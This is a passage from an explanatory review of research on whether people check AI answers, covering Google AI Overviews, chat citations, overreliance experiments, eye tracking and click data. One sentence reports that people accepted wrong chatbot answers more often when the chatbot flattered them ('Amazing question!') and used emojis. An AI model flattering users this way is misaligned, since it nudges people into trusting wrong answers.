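# How the placement and format of AI answers affect whether people check them

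## What checking an AI answer means and how it is measured

An AI answer is text that an AI system writes in direct reply to a question. Many people see AI answers on search results pages, where Google often puts an AI-written summary called an AI Overview above the links. Others ask a chat system such as ChatGPT or Claude and get a reply with citations, which are markers or links that name a source for a statement. AI answers also appear at work, as drafts and recommendations, and on company websites, where a chatbot replies on the company's behalf. A wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one, so readers may miss the error unless they check the answer. Checking means testing the answer against other evidence, for example by reading a cited page, comparing another source or redoing the work.

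Google shows AI Overviews in search results without users having to ask for them, and says they reach more than 2 billion people. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent 55,393 trending queries to Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, used 11,000 real search questions and got an Overview for 57.8% of them. Those Overviews averaged 83 words and seven references, while a GPT model with web search wrote 140 words on the same questions and typically cited three sources. Chat systems also differ in how many references they give. When Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, compared nine of them in July 2025, Claude gave exactly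 ten references every time and DeepSeek gave about two.

Missed errors at work and in customer service can lead to court cases. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. Courts in several countries have also punished lawyers who filed AI-written papers with invented citations, treating this as a professional failure to verify.

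### How often the answers are wrong

The AI company Oumi audited Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times. It entered questions from SimpleQA into Google Search and had another AI model grade the results. SimpleQA is a set of more than 4,000 hard factual questions with known answers. According to the Times report, carried by the Miami Herald, 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model.

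Google objected that people do not search for such questions and that SimpleQA itself contains mistakes. The mistakes probably matter little, since Google's models score within about three points of their SimpleQA results on a corrected version that Google built. The first objection is stronger. The questions are deliberately hard and all have one short answer, so the 9% error rate is weak evidence about searches for advice or for a summary of a dispute. The rate also covers only the fact asked for, so an overview could get that fact right, add a false one, and still count as correct. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that the audit does not show whether people would have done better with the ordinary links. Whether the cited pages support an answer is a separate question from whether it is true. Oumi rated only 39% of overviews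 as both correct and fully supported, and Xu and colleagues found 11.0% of individual claims unsupported in their own sample.

The evidence on chat answers is more piecemeal and goes out of date quickly. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) needed questions that chatbots get wrong and started with a public collection of failures. Current models could already answer most of them, so the team had to write harder ones. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) asked about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives. Three leading models were often right, but all three failed on the hardest question. Such errors are rarer than they were a year or two ago, and little in the wording helps readers spot them.

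### What each measure records

Researchers cannot observe checking directly, so they measure proxies for it. Blanchard and colleagues split the process into scepticism (noticing that an answer may need a check), verification (making the check, whether or not it succeeds) and reliance (letting the answer affect the decision). Of the 18 studies they tabulate, nearly all measure reliance, six look at verification and two look at scepticism. Researchers therefore infer much of what they believe about checking from people's final answers.

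Eye tracking comes closest to recording reading as it happens. It records fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, and researchers usually measure visual attention by total fixation time. Eye tracking can detect when a reader compares an AI Overview with the extracts visible below it without clicking. However, it cannot show whether someone looks at a passage for longer because they doubt it, find it interesting or have difficulty understanding it.

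Mouse hovers are an easier-to-record proxy for checking. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from the nine chat systems and told them nothing about the references. ChatGPT drew the most activity, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. A hover may open a preview that gives the reader enough information to check the answer, or the cursor may just be passing over the reference. People also read references without moving the mouse. With 12 students, the figures are preliminary, but they were low even though the task was to judge accuracy.

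Clicks are easy to count in bulk. A click rate is the share of page visits in which a person opens a link, or the number of links opened per search. In the Pew Research Center's browsing data, people clicked a source cited inside an AI Overview in 1% of visits. But people may click out of curiosity or to read more about something they already believe, and they can check without clicking, by using prior knowledge or the other results in view. Counting clicks on citations also misses checks made on pages the AI did not cite. In a study by Yazan and colleagues, 199 participants answered six questions with a chatbot's answer on screen while a browser extension logged every page they opened. Many opened websites, but only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited were ones the chatbot had linked.

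Time spent on a page is also an ambiguous measure. A long visit may mean careful comparison or a slow-loading page, and the extension in that experiment recorded which tab was active but not what the person did there.

Reported trust is the weakest guide to behaviour, because it can rise while performance falls. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that showing an AI-written explanation alongside the answer made people trust and rely on the AI more and catch fewer of its errors. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5 but did not check the references. Agreement with the AI is also a poor measure of checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which combined activity logs with people's own accounts, found that the version of the interface that produced more agreement was not the one that produced less checking.

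Catching errors is the outcome that matters most. To measure it, researchers need answers they already know are wrong, so they usually plant them, often at a far higher rate than people encounter in everyday use. Counting caught errors doesn't show how people caught them, and someone who rejects every answer will catch every error. Researchers therefore distinguish overreliance, which is accepting a wrong AI answer, from underreliance, which is rejecting a right one. Reducing one can increase the other. In Yazan and colleagues' data, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot did better when the chatbot was wrong and much worse when it was right.

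### When a check is worth making

A simple rule helps to sort out what a change of design might do. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. A person checks when

p × r × L > c

where p is the person's own estimate that the answer is wrong, r is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on it, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose time is worth $15 an hour, so that a two-minute check costs $0.50 and a 30-second check $0.125.

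| Situation | p | r | L | Value of checking | Two-minute check | 30-second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without a citation | 0.10 | 0.8 | $5 | $0.40 | skipped | made |
| A citation lowers p | 0.02 | 0.8 | $5 | $0.08 | skipped | skipped |
| Same citation, larger loss | 0.02 | 0.8 | $50 | $0.80 | made | made |

With $5 at stake, the short check is worth making when p is above about 3%, and the long one only when p is above 12.5%. Oumi's 9% error rate lies between the two, so a person who knew it and had a question of that kind would make the short check and skip the long one.

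In the second row, skipping the check is sensible if the citation marks an answer that really is safer. If the true chance of error is still 10%, a reader who skips the check loses $0.275 on average, which is the check's $0.40 value minus its $0.125 cost. A link can also lower c by turning a two-minute search into a 30-second look. The same link may therefore make checking quicker but also make it seem pointless, and experiments are needed to show which effect is larger.

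The term r is easy to forget. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) gives the example of a company's quarterly report. A reader who asks for the revenue figure can check it against the report, but if they ask whether the company is doing well, the answer is a judgement drawn from several sentences, which takes longer to check. A long answer also contains many claims, and each takes effort to check.

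The rule is a simplification because it assumes that finding an error prevents the whole loss and that people never abandon a right answer after checking it. Still, it is close to how some people describe their own behavior. One participant interviewed for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reported checking more when the possible harm was greater, when they knew less about the subject and when the answer seemed less logical. In the same study, 11% said they never verify answers.

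### The maze experiments

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of this idea, though it predates most AI search. Earlier experiments had found that people accepted wrong AI advice just as often when the AI explained itself, and some researchers blamed fixed habits of mind. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed instead that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the ease of going along with the AI. They argued that checking the explanation in the earlier experiments had taken about as much effort as doing the task alone, so the explanation saved no work.

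Five experiments tested the idea with 731 people recruited online. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and a simulated AI's suggestion of the correct exit. The suggestions were correct 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot runs. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw an explanation, usually the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, that path ran through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

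The first experiment (340 people) varied the size of the maze. On grids of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to overreliance. On the 50 by 50 grid, it reduced overreliance (estimated difference 1.74 on the statistical model's scale, 95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). This fits the theory, because a small maze is quick to solve with or without help, while a highlighted path through a large one saves a lot of searching.

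Next, participants got the path in words ("left, up, right, up") beside the maze instead of the highlight. This gave them the same information but took more effort to use. On both the medium and the large maze, overreliance was higher with the words than with the highlight, and no lower than with no explanation. An exploratory follow-up made the explanation easier to use by colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

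The fourth experiment varied the benefit of answering correctly. For 114 people solving large mazes, a correct answer earned $0.01 in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other, and overreliance was lower in the better-paid half. In the last experiment, 76 people chose repeatedly between solving mazes with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving them with an explanation for fewer credits. The lower offer was adjusted after each choice until it was near the amount at which the person had no preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for an explanation that highlighted the path than for a written one.

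These clear results support the claim that the effort of checking matters, but it is less certain how far they apply to AI answers on the web. A path through a wall is an error people can see without an outside source, so r was close to 1 for anyone who looked. The team had begun with a task closer to search, questions about Wikipedia passages with the relevant text highlighted, but stopped that experiment early because no large effect appeared. Many of those participants said they skimmed for keywords, which already took little effort. Like most studies in the field, the experiments recorded final answers and inferred checking from them.

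### Where people depart from the rule

Later experiments raised the stakes with AI-written text, and people responded in the direction the rule predicts, but only partly. In *Thinking – Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer, along with a chat assistant that was sometimes wrong on purpose. In their first study, participants who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Participants scored 31.5% on the problems where the assistant was wrong, compared with 45.8% for a group with no assistant. In a later study with 450 people, half earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest, but still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.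 Because payment and feedback came together, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from a higher L and how much from a better-informed p.

The same paper also reports the effect of a 30-second countdown on each problem, which made thinking harder. Under the rule, people should have followed wrong advice more often, but the rate hardly changed, at 72.3% with the countdown and 74.6% without it.

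Marcoccia and colleagues offer a sharper comparison because their participants could always decline to answer. In the versions with money at stake, a correct answer earned $0.10, a wrong one lost $0.10 and declining cost nothing, so answering made sense financially only when a person was more likely right than wrong. The researchers designed the AI's advice to be almost always wrong. In their second study, participants with access to the AI and money at stake were right about one time in six and declined 2% of the time. People without the AI also answered too often, but they declined 21% of the time and were right about one time in three. Among participants with the AI, having money at stake cut requests for its advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six questions and raised correct answers from 10% to 17%. In a later study, the advice appeared without being requested, as an AI Overview does. Having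 money at stake raised the share of declined answers from 1% to 7%, compared with 39% for people who had money at stake but no AI.

The most likely reason is that p is too low. In the second study, average confidence without stakes was 29.6 out of 100 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with the AI, who gave worse answers. Someone that confident sees little to gain from checking, even when an error would cost money.

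Yazan and colleagues found that checking looks more like a trait than a decision, which the rule does not predict. Their chatbot was right on half the questions, and a button on the page opened a web search. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened non-AI websites on all six questions and 63 on none. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no difference to whether people looked elsewhere. Low trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of checking. Believing that the question was hard for a chatbot also predicted it, which suggests that p had at least a small effect. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as a prior attitude, but they measured it after the task, so some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had looked and found mistakes.

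Opening more non-AI websites was not associated with more correct answers. This may be because the team picked each wrong answer from the most common misleading results on the web, so people who searched would often meet the same error again, and r was low. Consulting a second AI system was associated with higher accuracy, but the gain was clear only where the first chatbot had been right. The second system therefore mostly confirmed correct answers, and there is little sign that it exposed wrong ones. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot used a friendlier tone, opening with "Amazing question!" and adding emojis.

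## Where people look when an AI answer sits above the links

The links below an AI answer are the nearest evidence to check it against, and a reader who looks at both can compare them with little effort. Researchers use eye tracking to see how people divide their attention between the answer and the links. The tracker shines infrared light at the eyes and films the reflection from the cornea, and software works out where on the screen the person is looking. The software splits the recording into pauses, called fixations, and the quick jumps between them, called saccades. Researchers then draw a box around each part of the page, such as an AI Overview or a single link with its extract, and add up the fixations inside the box.

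The totals depend partly on the researchers' choices. In *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results*, Wu, Sanderson and colleagues (2020) counted fixations as short as 60 milliseconds because people move quickly over results pages, although earlier researchers had suggested a minimum of 200. They also had to exclude ten of the 40 people they tested because calibration failed.

Long before AI answers, eye-tracking research showed that people's attention concentrates at the top left of a results page. In 2005 the search marketing firms Enquiro and Did-it and the eye-tracking firm Eyetools found that people's eyes ran down the left edge of Google's results and moved right when something caught their attention. Search Engine Watch's *A New F-Word for Google Search Results* describes this F-shaped pattern, which the researchers called a "golden triangle". One of them later wrote in Out of My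 Gord's *The Evolution of Google's Golden Triangle* (2014) that the pattern arose because Western readers start at the top left and Google had taught them to expect the best result there.

That habit makes it harder to find a useful page further down. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, people searched for longer and succeeded less often when the right result was low on the first page, partly because they rarely looked there. The triangle also depends on the page layout. A later study by the marketing firm Mediative, covered in Search Engine Land's *New Google Eye Tracking Study Shows The Downfall Of The Golden Triangle*, found that people looked outside it as Google's pages changed.

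### The 2026 laboratory study

In *An Eye Tracking Study* (2026), Allawati, McKay and colleagues showed 36 people simulated Google pages with an AI Overview above ten ordinary links. The sessions took place in a laboratory at RMIT University in Melbourne in November and December 2025. Each participant read ten short scenarios, including one about a regular donor who wonders how much the average American gives to charity in a year. After each scenario, they clicked a link that ran a ready-made query and opened a results page. They could open the links on the page and take as long as they liked, but they couldn't change the query. The team left out health and politics to avoid upsetting anyone, which also removed subjects where people may have the most reason to check the answer.

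On an average page, participants looked at the AI Overview for 27.3 seconds and at all ten links together for 14.8 seconds, even though the links had 2.8 times as many words. Fixation time per word was 170 milliseconds for the Overview, 99.5 for the first link, 70 for the second and 34 for all ten links combined. The Overview's rate is about 350 words a minute, faster than most adults read ordinary prose, so the typical participant probably skipped some of it. At 34 milliseconds a word, participants must have left most of the text in the links unread.

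About 44% of each page was visible without scrolling. Over the whole session, the average participant spent 340 seconds looking at that part and 82 seconds looking at everything below it. Single fixations lasted about 232 milliseconds in both places, so the difference arose because participants made more fixations on the visible part. A link that contradicts the Overview is therefore easy to miss if the reader has to scroll to reach it.

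The map of all fixations still had the triangular shape, with the Overview now at the top. Below it, time and clicks fell from the first link downwards, much as in older studies.

How participants divided their time between the Overview and the links varied with the task. They spent 32.9 seconds on the Overview and 13.5 on the links when they needed to find a fact, 26.0 and 14.1 when they had to analyse information, and 25.9 and 18.5 when they had to understand a subject. The last difference was not statistically significant. People may turn to the links more when they want an explanation, but the ten tasks were split unevenly into three types, so one or two unusual topics could produce the same pattern.

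The Overview was always at the top of the page in the Melbourne study, so it is also unclear how much of the attention came from its position rather than its content. Allawati and colleagues suspect that people found the content interesting. They point to a 2010 experiment by Buscher, Dumais and Cutrell in which the first ordinary link drew more attention than the advertisements above it. People may look at the top item first but only briefly. In Out of My Gord's *Confessions of an Eye Tracking Junkie* (2005), 70% of people looked first at the top advertisements when these appeared with a box of news, shopping or local results, but some of those looks lasted a split second. The effect of position matters in practice because Google now puts AI answers at various places on the page, as Lewandowski (2026) notes. Experiments that move the answer to the middle of the page test this effect more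 directly.

Afterwards, 33 participants wrote about trust. Fifteen trusted the ordinary results more, 12 trusted the AI Overview more, and six gave mixed answers or saw no difference. But 15 found the Overview more useful, compared with 12 for the links. Eight people mentioned the need to check AI summaries, and some said they had used the links to confirm the Overview's claims. So at least a few of the 14.8 seconds on the links went to checking, although people don't reliably report how careful they are.

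Four participants complained that the AI did not cite its sources. The original Overviews had reference links, but the researchers removed them because they were hard to combine with the eye-tracking equipment. This seriously limits what the study can show about checking, because participants lost the shortest route from a claim to its evidence. Removing the links may also have lowered trust in the Overview or sent people to the search results below more often than the real page would. In Hamburg, Brüning Genannt Wolter, Haase and colleagues (2026) also used eye tracking in *Visual cues and trust in AI-generated search results*, which studied how what people see in an AI Overview relates to how far they trust it. They presented the work in September at SEASON (2026), a conference on search engines and society.

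The Melbourne sample was narrow as well. About three-quarters of participants were under 29, all had a university degree, and most used AI chat systems often. The study also had no group that saw the same pages without an AI Overview, so it can't show how long people would otherwise have spent on the links.

### Comparison with older direct answers

To fill that gap, Allawati and colleagues compared their figures with those of Wu and colleagues, who had studied direct answers, short passages that a search engine shows above the links. Wu's team gave 30 people 20 questions each, with links taken from Google in October 2019. Six participants saw only ten links. Twelve also saw one answer above the links, useful for half the questions and useless for the rest. The other 12 saw five answers, one at a time, in a panel they could click through.

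Allawati and colleagues found that the first link received 31% of fixation time with links alone, 20% with a direct answer and 9% with an AI Overview. They suggest that an Overview in effect pushes the first link down to fourth or fifth place. The comparison looks different when each share is multiplied by the total time on the page.

| Page | Fixation time on the page | Answer's share | First link's share | Time on the first link |
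|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten links (Wu and colleagues) | 12.5 s | none shown | 0.31 | 3.9 s |
| Useful direct answer and ten links (Wu and colleagues) | 19.2 s | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.8 s |
| AI Overview and ten links (Allawati and colleagues) | 45.7 s | 0.59 | 0.09 | 4.1 s |

People looked at the first link for about four seconds on every kind of page. Its share of viewing time fell because people spent longer on the page, and most of the extra time went to the answer. The ten links together got more time in the Melbourne study (14.8 seconds) than in the older study with no answer (12.5 seconds).

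The comparison is too weak to show whether AI Overviews affect attention to links. The two studies used different people, questions and page designs, about six years apart. The older study's answers averaged 53 words and came from existing web pages. The middle row counts only useful answers. The shares are not quite comparable either, because the older study's add up to all the time spent on answers and links, while the Melbourne figures leave about a tenth for other parts of the page.

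The comparison within Wu and colleagues' own experiment is better, because they assigned people to groups at random and gave everyone the same questions, though the control group had only six people. A useful answer cut the time people spent on the links and their extracts from 12.5 seconds to 9.7. Average time on the pages they opened fell more, from 85 seconds to 55. Much of the reading that an answer replaces would therefore have been on other websites, where readers would find fuller evidence.

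Useless answers had some of the same effects. People looked at them for 6.5 seconds on average, compared with 9.5 seconds for useful answers and about four for the first link when there was no answer above it. Time on opened pages still fell, to 60 seconds. Participants opened no link in six of 120 sessions (5%) with a useless answer and in two of 120 (1.7%) with links alone. Wu and colleagues take this as a possible sign of too much trust, but so few sessions are weak evidence for that.

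The useless answers were irrelevant rather than false. For a question about the difference between Medicare and Medicaid, two American public health insurance programmes, the useless answer was a warning about phone calls asking for financial information. Anyone who read it could see that it missed the point, and people moved on to the links sooner when the answer was useless. Readers don't get that clue from a false answer that addresses the question.

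People spent more than 70% of their fixation time on the results page looking at the panel of five answers. When the first answer was useless, they tended to click to the next answer in the panel instead of going down to the links.

### Reading or scrutiny

Allawati and colleagues did not plant errors or score what people concluded, so their data don't show whether people scrutinized the Overview or only read it. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), an experiment with health questions, did score people's conclusions. Participants gave fewer correct answers when the AI Overview was wrong. They also visited few pages, although some could have found a yes or no in the extracts below the Overview without opening a page. The Overview's prominence evidently did not make people examine it well enough to catch the error.

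Long looks at the links are ambiguous too. In the Melbourne study, people spent more time on the links when they rated the results as less relevant (a correlation of −0.33). They may have been searching for something the page lacked.

The path of people's eyes would reveal more about checking than total viewing time, because someone comparing an answer with a source should look back and forth between them. Wu and colleagues recorded such movements and found that people went back up the page less often when it had a direct answer. They see this as saved effort, which it is when the answer is correct. But careful comparison would make people return more often to what they had already read.

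### Cursor and scrolling records

Studies from the search marketing industry cover more people and use live Google pages, but their measures are cruder. The largest is Search Engine Journal's *846,000 Google Searches Reveal How AI Overviews Are Changing User Behavior* (2026). Eric Van Buskirk of ClickStream Solutions, an analytics firm, analysed US search sessions from February and March 2026, using data from Surfer SEO, whose audience is interested in marketing. The data include the cursor's position once a second. The cursor often follows the eyes when people read actively, but less so when they are distracted or idle.

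In searches for information, 45% of people were still active on the results page after 21 seconds when it had an AI Overview, compared with 22% when it did not. With an Overview, the cursor stayed still for more of the time (44%, compared with 29% without) but covered more of the visible page. Among people who scrolled back up, the median share of scrolling that went upwards was 47.5% with an Overview and 27% without.

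Van Buskirk reads this as careful comparison between results. That would conflict with the eye movements Wu and colleagues recorded, but there are simpler explanations. A share of 47.5% means the typical person who turned back went nearly all the way up, perhaps to reread the Overview or type a new query. An Overview also adds text to read and pushes the links down, so any return to the top takes more scrolling. Finally, Google chose which searches got an Overview, and Xu and colleagues found that these are far more often questions, which may keep people on the page longer anyway. A field experiment avoided this last problem by hiding AI Overviews from randomly chosen users.

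Van Buskirk also worked with the marketing analyst Kevin Indig on Growth Memo's *The first-ever UX Study of Google’s AI Overviews*, a smaller study of how far people read into an Overview, sponsored by two search marketing businesses. In March and April 2025, the pair recorded the screens of 69 US adults, recruited through the research site Prolific, who thought aloud while doing eight Google searches. Among people who looked at the Overview for at least five seconds, 88% clicked "show more" to expand a shortened one, but the median person scrolled through only 30% of it.

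The published average of 75% conflicts with the study's other figures, since the averages for individual types of search range from 34% to 54%. The median is more plausible, but it measures scrolling rather than reading. Someone with a large screen can read much of an Overview without scrolling, which may be why the average was 29% on desktops and 54% on phones. Still, many readers will probably miss a correction or a source near the bottom of a long Overview.

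Scroll depth was greater for health questions (52%) than for discount codes (34%), and greatest for practical tasks such as waterproofing boots (54%). Indig argues that people read further when they have more to lose, because they are sceptical. That fits the first two figures but not the third. People who scrolled further also tended to say they trusted the Overview more (a correlation of 0.38), which scepticism doesn't easily explain. Reading more may have increased their trust, or they may have read more because they already trusted it.

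After reading an Overview or a link, 18% of participants opened another result, a Reddit discussion or a video to double-check. The study also reports that people opened a second ordinary link "to be sure" in 38% of sessions with an Overview, and it does not explain the difference between the two figures. Both may be higher than in everyday searching, because participants had to explain their choices aloud and so had a reason to look careful.

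## How an AI answer changes clicks to websites

Readers who want more evidence than the short extracts on a results page have to open a website. Browsing software can log those visits for far more people than researchers can test in a laboratory, so the change in clicks is the best-documented effect of AI answers.

### The Pew browsing data

Some of the best-known figures come from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Its study *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software on their devices. In March 2025 they made 68,879 distinct Google searches and visited results pages 91,121 times. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview.

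Pew found that people clicked a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an Overview and 16% of pages without. These categories are a little rough because Pew recorded only the first three cited sources and treated a session as over once the person had left the browser for five seconds.

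Searches that produce Overviews differ from those that don't, so Chapekis and colleagues also fitted a regression to the data. It estimates how the odds of a click (the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking) change when an Overview is present, accounting for the wording of the query and each person's tendency to click. The coefficient for an Overview was −0.68 on a logarithmic scale, which means the odds of a click were roughly half as high when an Overview was present (e to the power of −0.68 is 0.51). Applying that ratio to the odds for pages without an Overview, where the click rate was 15%, gives a click rate of about 8%, which is what Pew observed on pages with one.

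The gap was smaller for longer queries. Each extra word moved the coefficient about 0.02 towards zero, so for a ten-word query it would be about −0.49, and the odds of clicking would fall by a little under 40%. Perhaps people who type long queries are more likely to want something that a short summary can't give them. Differences between people were larger than these effects. Someone one standard deviation above average in their tendency to click had about five times the average person's odds of clicking.

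In a regression, an Overview was associated with about 60% higher odds of ending the session, but only about 18% higher odds for queries phrased as questions. Because Overviews appear most often for questions, the raw gap in session endings, 26% versus 16%, may overstate how strongly Overviews are linked to people stopping there.

None of this shows that Overviews cause people to click less. Google decides which searches get one, and someone who wants to know the date of Easter might not have opened a page anyway. The regression adjusts for the query's wording but can't adjust for what people wanted. Pew also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so it will have put some searches in the wrong group. Such errors usually make two groups look more alike, so they probably don't explain the gap. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Google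 rejected the findings, blaming "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

### An experiment that hid the Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, chose at random who saw Overviews in order to isolate their effect. They recruited Americans through Prolific in January 2026. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and install a Chrome extension that recorded their searches, clicks and visits. The extension first checked the previous 20 days of browsing to exclude people who used the computer mainly for paid surveys.

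The 1,065 people who passed kept the extension for two weeks. For 396, it only recorded what they did on ordinary Google. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the gap. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page, for every search. In the first two groups, more than 95% said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure, which means few of them can have changed their behaviour because they had guessed the purpose.

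Those two groups made 70,132 searches. About 42% of the searches triggered an Overview, and the researchers could identify these even when the extension had removed it. They counted outside clicks, which are non-advertising clicks from anywhere on the results page to other websites. They also counted zero-click searches, in which the person opened no outside website from that page.

| Searches | Measure | Ordinary Google | Overviews removed |
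|---|---|---|---|
| Overview due | Outside clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Overview due | Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| No Overview due | Outside clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| No Overview due | Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |
| Overview due at the top | Outside clicks per search | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview due lower down | Outside clicks per search | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On searches that would trigger an AI Overview, showing the Overview cut clicks to outside websites by 38%. Of every 100 such searches, 28 led to an outside website when people saw an Overview, compared with 46 when they didn't.

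Searches that would not have triggered an Overview provide a check on the method. The extension changed nothing on those pages, so the two groups should have behaved alike, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance.

The same searches also help in judging the Pew data. On ordinary Google, people made 0.63 outside clicks per search when no Overview appeared and 0.38 when one did, or 40% fewer. Pew made the same kind of comparison, and the result here is very close to the randomised estimate. In this sample, Google's choice of which searches get an Overview therefore explained little of the gap. That choice could have mattered more in March 2025, when Overviews were rarer.

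The April draft is preliminary. According to PPC Land, a June revision covered 68,089 searches, which averaged 0.37 clicks each with an Overview and 0.62 without, a fall of 39.8%. Nearly all the effect came from searches for information, where removing the Overview added 0.26 clicks per search. The team found no clear effect on searches for a particular site or for something to buy, but it had fewer of those.

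After the first two weeks, Agarwal and Sen swapped the groups. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that clicks fell among people who got their Overviews back and rose among people who lost them. Only about 60% of participants had kept the extension by then, but the result is good evidence that the effect starts quickly and is reversible.

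*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites a second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues, that also found about 40% fewer clicks on searches with an Overview. It also gives an industry estimate that Overviews appeared on 43% of US searches by mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier. Across all searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, including those that would not trigger an Overview, users clicked 0.52 times per search on ordinary Google and 0.64 times with Overviews removed. That overall loss of about 19% would grow if Google showed Overviews on more searches.

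### Position on the page

When the Overview was at the top, people made 0.32 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.60 when the extension removed it. When the Overview was lower down, removing it made no difference to outside clicks (see the last two rows of the table).

Agarwal and Sen planned this comparison in advance, but they did not randomise the position. Google chose it, and may put an Overview lower when it expects people to want a particular website. In the group without Overviews, people made 0.60 clicks where the Overview would have been at the top and 0.69 where it would have been lower, which suggests a modest difference between the two kinds of search. Fewer than a fifth of Overviews were in a lower position, so the result for that position is less precise. Position is a plausible cause, but this experiment can't separate its effect from that of the type of question.

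The first ordinary link lost the most clicks, getting 0.12 per search with an Overview at the top, compared with 0.23 without one. In the eye-tracking comparison, people looked at the first link for about four seconds with or without an answer above it. If both results hold, some people still read the link's extract and then decide they don't need the page.

### Who stopped clicking, and whether they minded

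Before the experiment, participants rated how comfortable they were using AI tools to find information. When the extension removed Overviews, comfortable and less comfortable people opened about the same number of websites. When Overviews appeared, comfortable people made 0.14 fewer clicks per search than less comfortable people. People with more trust in AI-generated information showed a similar pattern (0.10 fewer clicks), but the evidence that Overviews caused this difference is too weak to rely on. Overviews also reduced clicks more among people over 37 than among younger people.

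Removing Overviews for two weeks did not make people less happy with Google. At the end, both groups rated their satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Their stated trust in AI-generated information also hardly differed, even though removing Overviews changed what people did.

Agarwal warned in an interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that people could get a small gain in convenience and forget it after two weeks. The satisfaction ratings also can't show whether people found correct answers, because someone who believes a false Overview has no reason to be dissatisfied.

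### Why the two studies' click rates differ

Pew's rate of 8% is much lower than the 28% of searches that led to an outside website in the experiment. Overviews can't explain the gap, because it is similarly large without them, with rates of 15% in Pew's data and 50% in Agarwal and Sen's ordinary Google group.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted. Pew looked at the next page after each visit to a results page, and people made about 1.3 visits per distinct search. If someone opens a link, comes back and then stops, Pew may record one visit with a click and one without, while Agarwal and Sen record a single search with a click. Their figure of 0.38 is also an average number of clicks, so a person who opens three links adds three. Pew also had to match each visited page to search results it collected weeks later. Where the results had changed, a real click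 would look like a visit to an unrelated site.

The participants also differed: Pew's panel represented US adults, including people who seldom search, while Agarwal and Sen accepted only active desktop Chrome users.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) reports that 31.1% of Google queries led to an outside website, based on records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. Because definitions vary so much between studies, only comparisons within a study mean much. Pew's data and the experiment gave fairly similar results on that basis. With an Overview, the click rate was 47% lower in Pew's data and clicks were 38% lower in the experiment.

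The studies also found that people rarely click the citations. In an article about the revised results, Agarwal and Sen say that links inside Overviews produced about 8% of all clicks. If that figure covers only searches where an Overview appeared, it means about three clicks per 100 searches, more than Pew's 1% of visits.

### A case where clicks moved to the sources

People sometimes use the citations in an AI answer. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment run on the Washington Post's website in October and November 2024, before the newspaper launched its AI search feature. Of 37,561 readers who used the site's search box, 26,639 got the usual list of articles. The other 10,922 got the same list with an AI answer above it that cited up to five articles.

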